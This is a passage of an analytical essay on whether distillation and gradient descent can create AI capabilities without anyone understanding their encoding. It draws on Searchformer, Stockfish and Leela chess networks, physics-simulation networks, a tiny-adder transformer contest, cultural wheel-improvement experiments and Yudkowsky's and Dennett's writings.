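The American models that Chinese companies copy also learned from others, because their training began with text that people wrote. A very simple program casts doubt on R3's claim that every such chain of teachers and students starts with a teacher that got its capability from optimization. A programmer could write a few lines that add two numbers by carrying digits, then train a network on the program's answers. The programmer knows why the method works, and no process had to improve it step by step according to a score.

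The chains of teachers behind more useful networks start with programs, people or models that learned from a reward, and often with a mixture of them.

### Copying a search algorithm

A-star is an algorithm for finding the cheapest plan, such as the shortest route through a maze. It keeps a list of unfinished plans and always extends the one with the lowest total:

total = cost so far + estimated cost still to come

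If one route has used 4 steps and needs at least 3 more, its total is 7. A-star extends it before a route that has used 2 steps and needs at least 6 more, which has a total of 8. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete route A-star selects is as short as any other. Programmers can prove this, so they understand the teacher's encoding completely.

*Beyond A\** (2024) describes Searchformer, a transformer that learned to imitate the A-star algorithm. Its training text contained planning problems, a log of the steps A-star took on each one, and the best plan. Models trained on the logs solved new problems more often than a larger model trained on ten times as many examples without logs. The researchers then trained the model to write shorter logs that still ended in the best plan, after which it needed fewer search steps than their version of A-star.

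Searchformer's basic skill therefore came from a method that people had worked out, and optimization only made it more efficient. It also helped that people understood the teacher. Programmers knew which steps of A-star to record, so its logs are accurate, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not match its computation.

### The ancestry of a chess engine

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) copied a much more complicated program, the chess engine Stockfish 16. The engine tries out sequences of moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and works backward, assuming each side will choose its best option. The researchers wanted to know whether a network could learn to give similar evaluations without searching.

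The training data came from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning for each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The largest student, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the estimate for a given position and move. To play, it makes this prediction for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest one.

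The researchers also ran a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose network estimates the value of a position:

| Player | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela's value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The student can't have memorized most of the puzzles, because only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. But its tournament rating implies, by the usual formula, that it would score only about 9% of the points in a match against its teacher.

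Some of the student's weaknesses came from what the data left out. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The researchers also recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the student wasn't trained to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five, and it sometimes moved aimlessly in games it had practically won. On Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the student's five best options all looked like certain wins, so the rating of 2895 partly reflects Stockfish's moves.

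Ruoss and colleagues accept R1, since they write that their method "requires a strong oracle solution to begin with". They also think the method is unlikely to do much better than its oracle, Stockfish, the chess engine that supplies the answers. Stockfish's own skill comes from both a search that people wrote and a neural network that scores positions. Ruoss and colleagues say that this network learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb about chess.

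Stockfish's later networks also learned from Leela, another chess engine. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (August 2020), experts had handcrafted the old scoring function. The first network to replace it learned from evaluations of millions of positions and made the engine more than 80 rating points stronger. For version 14, the Stockfish team trained the network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. According to the release notes for Stockfish 16, the team continued to use Leela's data. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) explains that Leela's networks learn by playing against themselves.

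So the student's chess ability traces back to programmers, chess experts and a network that trained by playing against itself. Even if a person thought of each change to the handcrafted parts, choosing which to keep involved some optimization. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having versions of the engine play each other, often over tens of thousands of games, and keep the ones that win.

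The experts' contribution has shrunk since then. Stockfish 16.1 removed the scoring function they had handcrafted, and for version 19, the Stockfish team used a Leela network to rescore all of its hundreds of billions of training positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a newer student that learned from Stockfish 17, so its teacher no longer used the experts' function.

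The hand-written search still matters, since adding search to Leela's value network raised its rating by 440 points in the tournament. Optimization produced part of the chess student's teacher, so the student is a poor counterexample to R3, but it also doesn't support the claim that optimization produced the whole teacher.

### Learning from equations

Physics simulators are clearer counterexamples, because people write them from known equations. In *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026) started with Walrus, a network trained on simulations of many physical systems. They trained it further on three simulations of a heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one, a process that soon becomes turbulent. Given the first few frames of a new simulation, Walrus then predicted how the simulation would develop.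 The layer of mixed fluid grew at nearly the same rate in the prediction as in the simulation, with a growth coefficient of about 0.02.

In laboratory experiments, the coefficient is usually 0.06 to 0.07, and physicists have argued for decades about why simulations give lower values. A version of Walrus trained only on two-dimensional slices of simulations predicted late growth at about the laboratory rate when given the first frames of real experiments. The student seems to have surpassed its teacher, but the better starting information may explain the whole difference, because simulators also get closer to the laboratory rate when they start from laboratory-like conditions. The researchers claim a match only for the late growth rate, not for the early stages or the details of the flow.

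A source can even be a neural network that nobody trained. Todorovic, Gianchandani and Ravela (2026), in *The Physics Is the Network*, built one for an equation that describes certain waves:

uₜ = −6u·uₓ − uₓₓₓ

Here u is the height of the wave at a point, uₜ is how fast that height is changing, uₓ is the slope, and uₓₓₓ is a third derivative, which depends on the wave's finer shape. Some units in the network compute uₓ and uₓₓₓ from the heights at neighboring points, and others multiply u by uₓ. The weights −6 and −1 come from the equation.

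This network was about as accurate as an ordinary numerical solver. The researchers compared it with three networks trained on waves of height 3. On waves between 2 and 4 high, the untrained network stayed close to the solver, while the trained ones made much larger errors. The untrained network's accuracy is unsurprising because it is the numerical method written as a network. But an engineer could still use it as a teacher, and its capability would have come from people who understood the equation.

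Natural selection is optimization, and it produced the people who write simulators, but it did not select them for their ability to solve wave equations. If having an evolved author is enough to make a program a product of optimization, then every program is one, including a calculator whose designer understood every part. R3 would then be true of all machines, and we would learn nothing specific about teachers from it.

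### Is pretraining distillation from people?

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in huge amounts of mostly human text. The calculation is the same as when a student model trains on a teacher's text, but here the "teacher" is millions of writers, most of whom were not writing for a student.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Imitation versus Innovation* that models trained this way are "efficient imitation engines", and compare the models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people already know. In their view, innovation requires contact with the world, because someone has to find out whether a new idea works.

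They tested this with puzzles about tools. In one, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid goes with coffee, but the pot would work in place of the sleeve. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. Several language models of the time were almost as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the one that would work.

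Another test used a machine that lights up when the right blocks are on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. Language models received the children's results in words and struggled to infer the rule. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. A current model's success wouldn't prove that imitation is enough, because developers now also train models with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

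Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that language models mimic people who have a model of the world, but don't have one themselves. A language model learns what a person did in some situation, but it never acts and sees what happens, so Sutton thinks it has no standard for whether an action was right. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

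Patel answered that imitation can prepare a model for learning from experience. A model that has learned reasonable approaches from people will get some answers right, and training can then reward those successes. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge isn't necessarily a mistake, but that in practice it has always turned out badly, because researchers become attached to it and methods that learn from experience outperform theirs.

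In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) disputes the word "imitation" and argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "10403, 101, 103" only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model has to factor 10403 to predict what follows it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to do this with large primes, but he argues that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the ability of the person who wrote the text.

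His other examples include the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists ran the experiment and recorded what happened, while a model has to predict the results from the rest of the text. A model also has to predict which mistakes a writer will make, though the writer can make them without trying.

Commenters on the post accepted that prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but some disputed the conclusion that the models are predictors "not Imitators". A training task shows what gradient descent rewards, but a network may score well in ways the task doesn't specify. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) warns against a related confusion, arguing that on any level where a model is merely a predictor of the next token, a person is merely a predictor of the next piece of sense data. Another commenter on the post thought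 the question was losing practical importance, since developers no longer train models on human text alone.

Sutton and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they have different kinds of text in mind. When someone gives an opinion or tells a joke, the model only has to match what that person wrote. Factors and experimental results also have to agree with facts outside the writer, so the model learns from those facts through the text. By the test in R3, pretraining is imitation because the model's score depends on agreement with the text. But the text reflects more than the writers' own abilities, so the model may learn to do things that none of them could do. It still depends on people, who had to do the multiplication or run the experiment.

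### Where the human teachers got their skills

If people are the teachers, R3 is true only if they got their capabilities from optimization. Natural selection gave them brains that can learn and use language, but it can't have given them most of what they write about. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or some 200 generations, which is probably too short for natural selection to have shaped anyone for algebra or programming.

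Culture accounts for much of the rest. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of how people in the Arctic learn to hunt seals. They have to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison them, and nobody could reason out every step alone. Young hunters copy their elders and sometimes make a small change. If the useful changes last and the harmful ones disappear, this is optimization too, with copying as one of its steps. Sutton agreed with this account but considered it a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals.

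But people also write down things they worked out by reasoning, such as the proof that A-star finds the shortest path. A language model that learns the algorithm from a textbook is learning from someone who understood it. Human text therefore passes on both skills that nobody can fully explain and methods that somebody designed and understood.

### A reward and no examples

R3 fits best when a model learns from a reward without examples to copy. AlphaGo Zero and Leela's networks, which learn in a similar way, are both such cases. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studied a Leela network called BT4, which plays at grandmaster level without searching. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

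People supplied the rules of chess, the search program and the training algorithm, all of which they understood, but they didn't supply any good moves. The network imitates its own search, as AlphaGo Zero's does, but training started with a network that couldn't play and used the results of games, with no earlier chess player to imitate.

In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's value network, playing without search, was rated 119 points higher than the student that had copied Stockfish. The two networks also differed in design and in how much of the game's history they received, so the gap doesn't show that rewards teach chess better than imitation.

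Reinforcement learning sometimes starts from a pretrained model. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from rewards, but its base model had already been trained on text written by people. The mathematical ability of a model distilled from R1 therefore comes from both that text and the rewards.

### What remains of the reply

R3 is false as a claim about every chain. A student can learn from a program or a set of equations that people understood, and its teacher then needed no optimization. A weaker version is enough for the reply:

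- R3, revised: the first source in a chain of copies got the capability in some way other than copying. People may have worked out how to do the task, optimization may have found a way to do it, or both may have contributed.

With this change, the reply still supports the conclusion that distillation shows copying rather than creation, if creating a capability means bringing it into the world for the first time. A chain of students always needs a source, but optimization need not have produced it. Networks can use their outputs to pass on both Searchformer's planning, which is based on a method people designed, and BT4's chess skill, which no person designed.

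The revision also limits which examples can support A5, the claim that engineers can create a capability without an understood encoding. The weights of a network that imitates A-star may be unreadable, but the ability to find an optimal plan came from people who understood exactly how to do it. Supporting A5 requires a source like BT4, whose capability came from optimization.

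## Can a capability be created when nobody understands its encoding?

A5, the conclusion of the argument from distillation, is that engineers can create a capability when nobody understands its encoding. Distillation is weak evidence for this, because the student learns something that another system can already do. A5 could still be true, and better evidence comes from training in which there is no capable system to copy, and from people who build or improve things with varying amounts of understanding.

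### What gradient descent uses

Gradient descent needs a score and, for each weight, the slope of that score. A network with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show what it doesn't need. The network multiplies its input by a and then multiplies the result by b. If the input is 1 and the desired output is 9, the squared error is (ab − 9)², and the slopes are

slope for a = 2(ab − 9) × b

slope for b = 2(ab − 9) × a

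Here are two training runs with small steps:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Starting output | 1 | 4 |
| Slopes at the start | −16 and −16 | −10 and −40 |
| Final weights | about 3 and 3 | about 4.38 and 2.05 |
| Final output | about 9 | about 9 |

Both networks end up with the same capability, but their encodings differ. The engineer chose the 9, but nobody chose 4.38 or 2.05, which came from the starting weights and the slopes. The formulas don't use a description of the finished encoding, so an engineer who had one could use it only indirectly, by changing the starting weights, the architecture or the loss.

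The slopes still contain a lot of information. Finding them by trial and error would require changing one weight at a time and running the network again after each change. For a network with 7 billion weights, that means 7 billion runs for a single training step. The training program avoids this because a network's calculation is a chain of simple operations, and the slope of each operation is known. The program works backward through the chain and gets every slope with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. The people who invented this procedure had to understand calculus, but not how any particular network would recognize speech or play chess.

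In reinforcement learning, the slopes depend on rewards instead of a desired output, but the program still computes only which way to move each weight.

### What engineers have to know

A 2026 contest to build the smallest transformer that can add shows how much knowledge goes into training even a tiny network. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs it, began by asking two AI coding tools to train a transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy, using as few parameters as possible. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other people then joined, and by April the smallest trained network on the contest's list had 62.

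Anyone who trains a network has to make good decisions about four things:

- The objective. The loss has to reward the capability that the engineers want. Ruoss and colleagues' chess student sometimes moved aimlessly in won games because its training scored every forced checkmate equally.
- The data. A carry from one column of a sum passes through the next column only when the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. The chance that four given columns in a row all do so is one in 10,000, so a network trained on random sums rarely gets to practice long carries. One contestant included many sums with carries early in training and gradually reduced their share. The proportion of random starts from which the network learned to add rose from about 10% to 100%.
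- The architecture. Adding requires a network to match up corresponding digits, and a transformer's attention can do that. Contestants found that trained networks with one layer did better than networks with two layers and the same number of parameters.
- The scale. Several contestants found that accuracy changed sharply at around 800 parameters. Developers of large models can't afford many full-size attempts, so they train smaller models and extrapolate. Suppose the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and then to 1.28 as the computation increases tenfold each time. Each step cuts the loss by 20%, so an engineer might predict about 1.02 for the next one.

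Engineers learn much of this by trial and error. According to Papailiopoulos, several teams independently settled on networks that represent each token with seven numbers. Later, a network that used only four numbers per token also learned to add, after its designer found a more compact way to store the weights. Seven was a good rule of thumb for one kind of network, but nobody had derived it from a theory.

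All of this is knowledge of a process. An engineer who has it can predict how changing the data or the size of the network will affect the loss or the accuracy. Knowledge of the product is the ability to explain what the finished weights do. A person can have either kind without the other. For example, a researcher might work out the encoding of a network that someone else trained without knowing how to train one.

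*Understanding Addition in Transformers* analyzes a one-layer transformer that had learned to add. The paper reports that the network splits a sum into separate streams of work, one for each digit, and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. It also starts calculating later than it could. The network had to be able to add before anyone could find out how it did so, which means its makers created the capability without understanding its encoding.

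These engineers understood addition, which helped them choose the data and the architecture, but they did not know what method the network would use. The programmers behind the chess network BT4 did not even know a method for their task. They knew the rules and the training algorithm, but they could not have written down how to judge a position at grandmaster level without searching.

### What Yudkowsky denied in 2008

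In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that a person's ignorance is a fact about that person's mind, so it can't be what makes a network work. When the man said that people would have to build AI without understanding it, Yudkowsky replied that even if they could, they would have no way to predict a good outcome.

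The essay lists five proposals for getting around the need to understand intelligence:

1. Run the most advanced neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet once it is complex enough.
3. Program in a huge number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Evolve an AI by simulating natural selection.

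Yudkowsky thought these proposals encouraged bad habits of thought, but that the belief behind them was "not necessarily false". He wrote that the fourth and fifth would eventually work, although the fifth might need a computer the size of the Moon.

Readers have since argued about what he was denying. Some say he was warning about safety, because he never told the man that neural networks don't solve problems, only that it is bad not to know how they do it. Others say he also expected the approach to fail. They point to his remark that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that "somehow birds magically fly", which is about whether the machine will fly at all, not whether it will be safe. He also promised success only for the last two methods, and the one that mentions neural networks was not among them. These critics add that the Montgolfier brothers built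 a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke lifted it.

Another reader suggests that Yudkowsky meant running a fixed algorithm on a very large network, not training a network until it acquires new algorithms. This is possible, but the essay doesn't draw that distinction.

The text contradicts the strongest charge against Yudkowsky, that he thought it impossible to build AI without understanding it. But he also went beyond warning about safety, writing that hopes held without insight tend to be unjustified. That has been a poor forecast. Engineers hoped that larger networks and more data would bring new capabilities, and they did. His point about ignorance was correct, however. Gradient descent works because the program uses information from the slopes, and it would work equally well if somebody understood the result.

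Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorized many things that acids can do but never made the philosopher's stone. The comparison suggests that working without understanding succeeds in some fields and fails in others partly because small improvements can be measured only in some of them. An alchemist who treated lead with acid couldn't measure whether the lead had become slightly more like gold, so alchemists needed a theory to choose which experiments to try. When a network gets slightly better at a task, its loss falls slightly, and the training program can keep the improvement and build on it.

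A commenter on the essay gave a different reason to doubt that insight would be the way forward. Some systems may be just "a mass of details", the commenter wrote, and mastering them requires mastering the details. Training has shown another option, which is to let gradient descent adjust billions of details that no person has mastered.

Yudkowsky's later position is much closer to A5. It appears in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The page says that people don't need to understand intelligence to produce it with gradient descent, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it either. It adds that understanding "may or may not be helpful in practice."

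Another page on the site, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, describes modern AI systems as "grown". It contrasts them with Deep Blue, a chess program that people wrote by hand and whose code they can inspect and explain piece by piece. Knowing a language model's architecture reveals almost nothing about what its individual weights do. The page doesn't take this as proof that intelligence is beyond understanding. It gives the example of fire, which people understand well enough to make and control, even though nobody can predict which fragment of a burning log will become the first ember to float away. It warns instead that growing an AI would be extremely dangerous if developers scaled the method up to superintelligence.

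### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett found the same dispute in the reception of Darwin. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (2009), he quotes Robert MacKenzie, who attacked the theory of natural selection in 1868. MacKenzie objected that, under the theory, whoever makes "a perfect and beautiful machine" does not need "to know how to make it". He complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom".

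Dennett accepts MacKenzie's summary and thinks Darwin was right. Dennett's *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* contrasts a "trickle-down" theory of creation, in which every clever thing comes from something cleverer, with Darwin's "bubble-up" theory. He sees a parallel in Alan Turing's work, which showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett told Big Think that both cases demonstrate "competence without comprehension". He thinks comprehension is an effect of having many competences, though people usually regard it as the source of competence.

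Natural selection is better evidence for A5 than Turing's machine, because nobody who understood the encoding made it. A calculating machine doesn't comprehend arithmetic, but its designer does, so Turing's machine shows only that the *user* of an encoding need not understand it. Even the calculator makers in Yudkowsky's parable could accept that. Training a network resembles Turing's case in that people design the procedure, but it resembles natural selection in that nobody designs the resulting weights.

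MacKenzie's complaint is mostly incredulity, and it relies on much the same principle as Paley's watch argument. But it's fair to ask why the machine works so well if nobody knew how to make it. Living things work well because organisms with useful variations left more offspring over a very large number of generations. A network works well because training adjusts it to reduce its loss on examples. In both cases, information about what succeeds shapes the design without anyone having to understand it first.

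Natural selection shows that capabilities can arise without anyone understanding their encoding. That alone doesn't prove A5, because A5 is about engineers, and people might not be able to do the same on purpose in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky's Moon-sized computer was a guess at how hard that might be. Gradient descent avoided this difficulty by computing which way to change every weight, so engineers did not have to wait for random variations to turn out well.

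### A wheel that got faster

People can also improve a device without understanding how it works. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes how Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested this in 2019 with students in France. The students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes.

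Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to set spinning, and an uneven arrangement that starts with the center of mass high makes it accelerate faster at first. Each of the four spokes has 12 possible weight positions, so there are 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and then passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next student in the chain. The average speed rose from 123.6 meters per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, closing more than two thirds of the gap to the maximum possible speed of about 154.

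After their five tries, the students saw ten pairs of wheels and had to predict which wheel in each pair would be faster. Students in the first generation averaged about 4.6 correct answers, and those in the last averaged about 4.5. Later students made faster wheels, but by this test they understood them no better.

In another 14 chains, the students also wrote a theory for the next person. This did not make the wheels faster, and it barely changed the test scores over the generations. Many of the theories covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited one of these did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they stopped trying arrangements from which they would have learned about the other factor.

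A team in Lyon doubted the test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of its members, explains that students could answer "no difference" to any question, although this was never correct. A student who assumed that all three answers were equally common would choose it about a third of the time, which could hide part of an improvement. If students went from knowing 60% of the answers to knowing 75%, but wasted a third of their choices on "no difference", their scores would rise only from 40% to 50%.

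The Lyon team built a similar wheel and wrote two longer tests without the "no difference" option. They also tested a control group that had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) then ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains, and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They removed the "no difference" option too, and they graded the written theories from 0 to 4. Again, the wheels got faster. Scores on the ten-pair test had no clear relationship with speed, but participants who made faster wheels tended to write better theories. The average quality of the theories rose from the first generation to the fourth. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practiced building wheels,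 not comparing pictures of them.

Their result has its own weakness, because everyone after the first generation read the previous participant's theory before writing a new one. A theory could therefore get better partly because people copied a good one and added to it, and a person who passes on a correct sentence about the center of mass doesn't necessarily understand it. The theories also got worse in the fifth generation, which the researchers attributed to a lack of motivation, since those participants knew that nobody would read what they wrote.

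Even in the original experiment, the students had some understanding to work from. Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". The five-try limit supports his view. A student with no hunches would need one try to measure a starting arrangement and four more to find out what moving each weight does, which would leave no tries for applying the lesson.

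In an earlier experiment, two of the same researchers had people and simulated learners make virtual objects (Derex and Boyd 2015, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*). Here too, they found that human reasoning was important for producing innovations, but that groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

The wheel experiments therefore show that people can improve a device faster than they come to understand it, but not that they can improve it with no understanding at all. The three teams disagree about how much the participants learned. Network training is a clearer example of improvement without understanding, because the training program adjusts weights without using any hypothesis about what each one is for, and the engineers usually don't look at individual weights while it runs.

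### Building a network by hand

Engineers can also start from an encoding they understand. Papailiopoulos's contest has a separate category for networks whose weights a person worked out rather than trained. Many contestants in both categories had help from AI tools.

One of these networks, *TinyAdder*, has 36 parameters and shows what it means to understand an encoding. A transformer's attention combines information from earlier tokens and gives each token a weight, which is proportional to the exponential of a score. In *TinyAdder*, the score changes by ln 10, the natural logarithm of 10, with each step of distance. The weight therefore changes by a factor of

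exp(ln 10) = 10

from one digit to the next, which is how place value works. If the digits 3 and 6 get weights in the ratio of 10 to 1, their combined contribution is proportional to 3 × 10 + 6 × 1 = 36. Anyone who knows why the designer chose ln 10 can predict what would happen with a different value. With ln 8, the network would treat the digits as if they belonged to a number in base 8.

These are some of the entries on the contest's list:

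| Network | How it got its weights | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest hand-coded network | A person worked them out | 10 | 100% |
| *TinyAdder* | A person worked them out | 36 | 100% |
| Smallest trained network | Training | 62 | 100% |
| Codex's first network | Training | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Claude Code's first network | Training | 6,080 | 100% |

In *57 Parameters Is All You Need*, Zarechnev (2026) claims to have trained a network slightly smaller than the one on the list. The hand-coded record would still be less than a fifth of its size. Papailiopoulos explains that hand-coded networks can be smaller because gradient descent doesn't have to find their weights.

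The parameter counts make the networks look smaller than they are. The contest counts a number once even if the network uses it in many places, and it doesn't count fixed information about the position of each token. *TinyAdder*'s designer also counted operations that only copy a value as zero parameters. A network with 10 parameters therefore does far more than ten multiplications. Most of the same rules apply to the trained entries, so the two categories' counts are roughly comparable with each other, but not with the billions of parameters that developers report for language models.

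The main limit of hand-coding is its scope. Schoolchildren learn a complete method for adding, so the contestants only had to translate it into weights. Todorovic and colleagues could build their untrained wave network for a similar reason, because they had the equation. Deep Blue shows that people can program abilities far more complex than addition, but it played only chess. People can't hand-code weights for holding a conversation or summarizing a legal document because nobody has a comparable description of how to do either.

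### Using an encoding to improve a trained network

Engineers can design part of how a network's weights encode something and leave the rest to training. The smallest trained network on Papailiopoulos's list represents each digit by three numbers. Learning these numbers separately for all ten digits would have taken 30 parameters. Instead, the designer required the digits to lie along an arc of a circle, which takes only three parameters to describe, and used training to find the best arc.

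The designer thus supplied part of the encoding, and gradient descent produced the rest. This makes the network a less clear example than its much larger predecessors of a capability created without anyone understanding its encoding. The trained networks in this contest shrank partly because people built more of their own understanding into them.

Understanding an encoding can also help people improve a network after training. In 2025, researchers studying how language models add found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control carrying, with different heads handling carries of different lengths. These heads don't attend well to the whole of a long number, so the models struggle with long sums. Using this explanation, the researchers intervened in Mistral-7B's internal activity as it answered, which raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%.

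An engineer can also use an encoding without understanding it. One contestant cut a trained adder from 311 parameters to 275 with a standard mathematical method for approximating a table of numbers by a simpler one. The method works directly on the weights, but nobody has to know what the weights do.

### Unnecessary, unhelpful and insufficient

If creating a capability means giving it to a system that lacked it, the one-layer adder shows that this can be done without anyone understanding the encoding. Machines could already add, so AlphaGo Zero is a better example for the two stricter meanings of creation. Its engineers could not have explained in advance how its network would judge a position.

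Understanding is still helpful. The hand-coded adders are smaller than the trained ones, and the repair to Mistral-7B depended on knowing which heads to change. Partial understanding can hurt as well as help, as it did for the students who inherited an incomplete theory of the wheel. But their trouble came from believing the theory was complete, and a better one would have helped them.

Understanding an encoding also isn't always enough to create the capability. A person may know an encoding that works and still be unable to get a network to learn it. For example, gradient descent doesn't find the tiny adders that people have coded by hand. Knowing how one small part of a model works also doesn't tell an engineer how to build the rest. But people who don't understand the encoding still need a method. Yudkowsky mocked those who imagine hitting the problem of AI with "a really big rock", such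 as a quadrillion dollars. Computing power produced capabilities only when combined with a suitable objective, data, architecture and training algorithm.

An understood encoding may also be necessary for something other than creation. To check an entry, Papailiopoulos's program tries 10,000 random sums and ten difficult ones. There are about 10²⁰ possible pairs of numbers. A network that gets one sum in 1,000 wrong would almost certainly fail the random test, but one that gets one in 100,000 wrong would pass it without a mistake about 90% of the time:

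0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90

If the errors are concentrated in sums with long carries, random tests are especially likely to miss them. A person can follow how a hand-coded network handles a carry and work out whether it will do so correctly for every pair of numbers. When nobody understands a network's encoding, engineers can show that it adds correctly on the sums they have tried, but they have much less evidence about the rest.
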